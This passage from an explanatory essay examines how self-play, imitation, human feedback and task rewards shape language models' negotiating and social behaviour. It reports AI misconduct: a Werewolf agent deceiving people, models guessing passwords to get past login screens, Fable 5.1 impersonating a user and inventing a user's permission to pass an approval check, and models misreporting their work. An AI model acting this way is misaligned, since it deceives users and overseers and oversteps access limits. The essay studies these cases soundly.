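In the mixed game, each player kept its own points, while in the cooperative game both received the sum of their points, up to 19. The table gives average scores before and after training. The after-training scores come from the best round for the cooperative game with people, and from the model after ten rounds for the other columns. A deal is efficient if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less.

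| Game and partner | Score | Games with a valid agreement | Games with an efficient deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Mixed, person | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative, copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Cooperative, person | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

Most of the improvement carried over to people, though no theoretical result guarantees this in either game. But the model improved mainly at following the rules and completing the game. Before training, it made formal errors, such as proposing items that didn't exist, in 14% of mixed games and 56% of cooperative ones. After training, it made them in fewer than 1%. The share of its messages containing a false or inconsistent statement fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one.

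The model showed little sign of bargaining better with people. In the mixed game with people, scores rose with each round of training (a correlation of 0.29), but this trend disappeared when Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in a deal (−0.04). Dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. With a copy, scores rose with training even among completed deals, so any skill beyond reaching agreement apparently worked only on the copy. The model also did worse with people in the cooperative game, where 38% of games ended in an efficient deal, compared with nearly 90% with a copy. Some of that gap arose because some people didn't read the model's long messages in full.

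Imitation worked about as well as self-play for GPT-3.5 and took one round of training. After fine-tuning on 300 human negotiations, the model averaged 4.8 points with people in the mixed game, compared with 4.9 after self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7, and a third brought no further gain.

Strictly competitive training failed outside self-play. The model reached more and more agreements with its copy, but it failed to reach one in about 95% of preliminary games with people, largely because it had learned to submit the other player's share. It also failed to improve against GPT-4.

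This result does not contradict the guarantee, even though the strictly competitive game is the one the guarantee covers. Imitating above-average games is not one of the methods known to converge on a minimax strategy, and the model had few successful games to learn from. Also, both players score 0 if they make no deal, and 0 is the most a minimax player can be sure of in this game. A model that never reaches a deal therefore satisfies the guarantee, although it is useless as a negotiator.

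Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative training carried over either because ten rounds left little time to develop private habits, or because a language model has learned from so many writers that its copies behave somewhat like a varied population. The starting model may have had the same effect as the penalty in Diplomacy. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. Different language models coordinated well in a game of hints and guesses, and in three kinds of situation they always gave the hint that people would give. But they scored low in a small version of Hanabi, so conventions learned from text don't cover every game.

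### Recent tests with people

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 pair people with language models trained through self-play. *One Model, All Roles* tested its models in conversations and games with other models. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), people assessed finished games of Werewolf but didn't play in them.

Ye and colleagues tested a game-trained model with 14 people who had each played more than a thousand games of Werewolf. Besides the 20 games between teams, they ran 30 with mixed groups of people and models. Their model won 61.8% of its games and the people won 54% on average, a difference well within the margin of error. When asked whether the model was a person or an AI, people were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

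But this model was trained with a varied group of models, because the researchers found that self-play and imitation could both lead to rigid strategies. For example, a model could play well when two players claimed to be the seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did. The result is therefore good evidence for training with varied partners, but it provides little evidence about self-play.

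People also bargain differently from language models. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had people and models play a conquest game with private negotiations and non-binding deals. People accepted 56.3% of deals without a counter-offer, while models accepted 67.6%. People were also significantly less reliable partners. If copies behave like these models, self-play gives a model too little practice with refusals and broken promises.

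Large gains against other models therefore need a test with people. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer captured 84% of the available bargaining gain from sellers played by a language model, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. The buyer may do equally well against people, but Lewis and colleagues' strongest negotiator did less well against people than against another model.

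### Skill that is alien or exploitative

Self-play can produce behaviour that people don't understand, such as the reversed proposals in the strictly competitive game. Average scores may hide this problem, because a team can score reasonably well when the person does all the adapting. In Overcooked, the self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that such adjustments explain why the agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones.

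Human data makes a model easier to work with, but in a competitive game it can make the model better at exploiting people. *MultiMind* (2025) describes an agent for a short version of Werewolf that estimates how suspicious others are of it. For games with eight volunteers, the researchers trained the part that makes these estimates on human data. The agent had the highest win rate of the five agents tested and received the fewest votes from people. The researchers believe the human data helped it deceive people but may have made it slightly weaker against other agents than the version trained by self-play.

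A penalty for departing from human play wouldn't prevent this. It discourages moves that people rarely make, but people often lie in Werewolf and bluff in negotiations. A model held close to their behaviour can still lie and bluff, and can choose to do so when it works best.

Liao and colleagues' model became more truthful even when it kept only its own points, so exploitation isn't inevitable. Three Diplomacy experts who reviewed anonymised games each chose a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

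To detect exploitation, researchers need to report the human partner's score as well as the model's. Lewis and colleagues' strongest negotiator beat people by 4.6 points to 4.2, while their imitator lost by 4.7 to 5.8. The training was a success if judged only by who won, but the negotiator scored no higher than the imitator, and its human partners scored 1.6 points less.

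## Which kind of training will shape future models' social skill

Developers will probably keep combining human text, human judgement and checkable rewards, as they do now. It is less clear which of these signals will most affect how models treat people and one another, or whether games between models will matter more. The most influential signal does not have to supply the most data. For example, a model could learn all its negotiating phrases from human text but learn when to refuse a deal from a few thousand scores.

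### What laboratories disclose

Two documents from September 2026 describe how leading companies train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model learned from public web pages, other datasets and text written by other models. In post-training, Anthropic tried to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, a written statement of values. The company employs crowd workers to choose between responses, and its reinforcement learning included programming, mathematics and using ordinary computer software.

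OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a form the European Union requires. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work, and it may use ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the form's level of detail is a compromise that protects trade secrets. The form covers data sources but has no section on rewards, so a company can complete it without revealing whether a thumbs-up raises a reply's score.

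Anthropic trains on conversations that users submit as feedback and on those of users who have opted in, according to its notice on model training.

| Possible source of social skill | What the companies disclose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | OpenAI used over 10 trillion tokens, partly from earlier models | How much of it people wrote |
| Raters | Anthropic's crowd workers choose between responses | How much their choices count towards the reward |
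| Users | Both companies train on some conversations | Whether users' ratings serve as a reward |
| Simulated users | Anthropic uses them in tests | Whether it also trains with them |
| Other models | Neither company's training summary mentions self-play | Whether they use it |
| Tasks with no other party | Anthropic trains on programming and mathematics | What share of training they make up |

Neither summary mentions self-play, but this is only weak evidence that the companies don't use it, because both contain little detail about methods. Later disclosures have added little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of Anthropic's next card, from November.

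### Imitation as the starting point

The case for imitation is that it comes first in training. Reinforcement learning starts from a model trained to imitate human text and can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, so what people have written limits what later training can select.

The effect of human-feedback training depends heavily on how often the starting model already shows a behavior. Suppose β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, and raters score a blunt refusal 0.7 points above the usual reply. Training then multiplies the odds of a blunt refusal by exp(7), or about 1,100. If the starting model refused bluntly once in 1,000 replies, the trained model does so 52% of the time, but if it did so once in a million replies, the trained model does so about once in 900.

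Hua and colleagues ran into this limit when reinforcement learning failed to improve their Craigslist buyer until demonstrations had taught it to open with low offers. Starting from an existing model also saves work. Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes how three companies trained models to act as agents. All three started with a strong base model, and Cursor's came from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi.

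But the same arithmetic shows how far later training can change a model. In the example, a lead of 0.7 points turned a rare habit into the usual one, so what a base model can do is a poor guide to what users will see. Post-training also probably explains the gap in persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o.

The text that models imitate is changing too. The earlier GPT models that wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's training data had already been through post-training. If raters had taught them a friendly way of declining requests, the new model could learn it by imitating their text. Models can also learn skills from games through text. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains expert players through self-play and then turns their decisions into text for later training. Imitation will probably remain a large part of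 training, even if human writing has less influence on how models behave.

### Daily feedback and its costs

Companies can measure users' satisfaction every day. If users rate one reply in 1,000, a service that sends 100 million replies a day collects 100,000 ratings, but the company may need months to learn whether those users keep paying. Ratings are therefore a quick but imperfect guide to future income. If a company trains on them, people may use its service more, which brings more ratings and a better reward model.

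Some companies have followed this logic. Meta trained a model on predicted hearts, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 included a reward based on users' ratings. Human trainers review Claude's responses during training, according to Anthropic's description of its safety work. Developers may use users' ratings directly to reward today's leading models, but this is only an inference. A conversation with a thumbs-down could also serve as an example of a mistake to correct.

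The strongest objection is that companies have legal and commercial reasons to limit this kind of training. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also tests its models for harmful manipulation. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Still, rewarding models for winning people over would make it harder to keep later ones below that range.

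Many customers also pay for results. A business that uses an agent to process invoices wants correct totals, not compliments. Qian, Liu and colleagues observe in *UserRL* that developers train most reinforcement-learning agents to complete tasks rather than satisfy users. The forecast that human feedback will dominate is therefore more plausible for consumer products that earn more when people spend longer with them. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its update suggests that obvious flattery is bad for business even for these products, but subtler flattery might not be.

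### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) raise a more basic objection to human feedback in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver was a leading figure behind AlphaGo. They call a rater's verdict "human prejudgement" because the rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained on such verdicts can't discover a strategy that raters undervalue.

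Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

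Grounded rewards could prevent some of the failures of ordinary feedback. In Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, for example, a rating given on the day of travel would have penalized the lie about the ticket. Later ratings would help less with false beliefs, because users often keep them.

People also remain part of the reward. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes, sales and profit as well as heart rates and exam results. They suggest a reward with two levels. If a user asks to get fitter, the model pursues measured signals such as sleep and daily steps, while the user's satisfaction adjusts how much each signal counts. They argue that this could let developers gradually correct a bad reward, though they accept that it isn't guaranteed. A model might still raise satisfaction by steering the user towards easy targets, which would bring sycophancy back at the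 upper level.

Learning social skill from experience may also be slow, because advice about a quarrel may take weeks to turn out well or badly, while a proof checker can give an answer without waiting for events in the world. Silver and Sutton themselves expect such delays to slow learning from physical experience. According to Vollenweider (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported first investment of about $1 billion. The investment shows that its backers have confidence in learning from experience, but it isn't evidence that the method will teach social skill.

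Silver and Sutton do not predict a return to self-play. They credit it with producing agents that mastered games such as chess, Go and poker, which are closed problems with precisely defined rewards, but say those agents never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

The forecast that games between models will become a larger part of training depends on three premises: agents will increasingly deal with other agents, their owners will want them to win, and practice against other models will be the best way to make them win.

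The first two premises already have some support. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Microsoft's SocialRL project is another sign of demand. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story, Anthropic has consulted law firms about how insistent its agents should be when bargaining for users, when they should check with the user, and how far they should trust other agents.

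In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 Claude agents traded employees' belongings and made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reports that agents based on the stronger Opus model made about two more deals on average than those based on the weaker Haiku. Opus agents also sometimes got better prices for the same kind of item, but the participants didn't always notice. Users' ratings would therefore teach a model less about bargaining than a reward based on the price itself.

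Companies might pay for such training even if it leaves them all worse off. Suppose two companies bargain over a fixed sum. Training an agent costs 1, and a trained agent takes 3 from an untrained one. If only one company trains its agent, it gains 2 and the other loses 3. If both do, their advantages cancel out and each loses the 1 it spent. Each company does better by training whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

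The third premise is weaker, because instructions alone can make a model a much better negotiator. GlobeNewswire describes a competition where entrants from over 40 countries designed agents, which negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. The creator of the winning agent, NegoMate, told it to prepare by analysing its role, weighing each issue and deciding when to walk away. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones. Other agents often walked away from an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to care only about winning. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much value as possible.

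By contrast, in a book-swapping test that Anthropic published in September 2026, the agents told to be toughest did slightly better. More cooperative agents sometimes accepted a worse swap so that everyone got a book. The two results are compatible if toughness works on accommodating partners but drives away less patient ones. Training on outcomes could therefore produce either style, and an agent may learn to be warm only because warmth gets better results.

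Self-play also lacks a clear target in most negotiations because the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't cover them. *SPADE* (2026) identifies sparse rewards and an open-ended environment as further difficulties with language.

Researchers are working on these problems. *GameSmith* (2026) still uses only zero-sum games, but it generates new ones automatically so that models don't depend on a few games written by hand. A study by He and colleagues used social games, partly because AI judges are expensive, noisy and easy to exploit, and found gains in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

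Prime Intellect, which develops systems for training models, lets developers judge each role in a game by its own past rewards. If sellers usually earn 7 points and buyers 3, a buyer who earns 4 has done well, but the result would look poor against a shared average of 5. Its system also supports simulated users, which stay fixed by default. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues explain that a single simulated user is a poor training partner because its replies are too much alike. The model learns narrow tricks that exploit the most common replies and work badly with real users. One of their remedies is to make the simulated replies more varied.

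But researchers also use the word "self-play" for work with little social content. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model creating tasks and learning from them. In one system, a single model puts bugs into software and then fixes them. Training several models together doesn't necessarily teach social skill either. In *Co-RL*, Li (2026) rewards different models according to one another's answers and reports average gains of 3.0–8.6% on text-based reasoning tests. A bug fix is easier to check than the fairness of a deal, so this kind of work may absorb much of the effort that could have gone into social games.

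Some jobs combine both kinds of work. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) simulates customer support at a company that sells computer parts, and its developers built it to train and test leading models. An agent has to deal with customers' problems, but it can learn to do so without self-play.

### Spill-over from tasks with no other party

A model could also pick up social habits from tasks that involve nobody else. If training rewards it for getting past every obstacle in a program, it may come to treat a person's refusal as one more obstacle. Such tasks are already a large part of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents a reinforcement-learning method designed for long, steady improvement, and highlights the results in science and programming. The three companies that Schmid describes all reward checkable outcomes, and add AI judges for open-ended qualities such as style.

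Anthropic has documented a related case in some of its computer-use tasks, where the model faced a login screen without a password and could earn a reward by guessing a common one, such as "admin123". Anthropic then tested its models on tasks that had not shown this fault in training. Every model tried to find or guess credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded such tricks or left room for them, and removed these environments from future training until it can improve them.

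A login screen is a sign that somebody has restricted access, so guessing the password already means ignoring that person's wishes. Some incidents from Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1 were more clearly social. In one, an agent working for Fable refused to post a review without direct instructions from the user, so Fable started a new agent and posed as the user when writing to it. In another, Fable got past an approval check by making up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anthropic's monitoring found this kind of circumvention in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and the company believes the model was trying to finish the user's task.

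It is uncertain whether computer tasks caused these deceptions. Anthropic didn't compare the model with one trained without the faulty tasks, and human text contains many examples of people pretending to have permission. The model's habit of considering its graders is also hard to trace to reinforcement learning. At the start of that training, Mythos 5.1 already mentioned a grader in most of its long programming tasks, even though the prompts didn't. The rate hardly changed as training went on, so the model had probably acquired the habit earlier.

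Spill-over can also improve behaviour. Sulat, a website that tracks AI models, cites an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to encourage traits such as truthfulness and humility. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on unrelated tests of deception and reward hacking. This shows only that a trait can spread from one subject to another, because the model was trained on conversations rather than on checkable tasks with no other party. The Nemotron-Cascade lineage, which became more cooperative after training to obey explicit constraints, is more relevant evidence.

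Spill-over therefore probably matters, but nobody can yet predict in which direction it will change a given model's behavior. Developers may be able to influence it. Anthropic's classifier flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for misreporting its own work in about 0.45% of training episodes, compared with 0.20% for the later Fable 5. Some of the difference may come from the different mix of tasks each model trained on.

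### Observations that would favour each forecast

For the next few years, human text will probably still supply most of the social behaviour that models are capable of, while judges and checkable tasks determine which of that behaviour they use. Games are likely to matter most for agents sold as negotiators. This is a guess based on partial disclosures, and several observations could change it.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
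|---|---|---|
| Imitation stays dominant | Models trained on similar text bargain alike despite different rewards | Models built on the same base model bargain very differently |
| Human feedback dominates | Companies disclose that ratings or return visits make up much of the reward | Sycophancy keeps falling in products that depend on frequent use |
| Games between models grow | System cards describe training against other models, with tests on people | Well-instructed agents keep matching those trained on games |
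| Checkable tasks shape social behaviour | Models trained without the faulty computer tasks also invent fewer permissions | They invent permissions just as often |

Anthropic's removal of the faulty tasks will be only a rough test, because the company will also change other things in its next model. A better test would compare copies of one leading model from each stage of training, as Liu and colleagues did with small open models. A company could have every copy negotiate with the same people and publish the results without releasing the copies.
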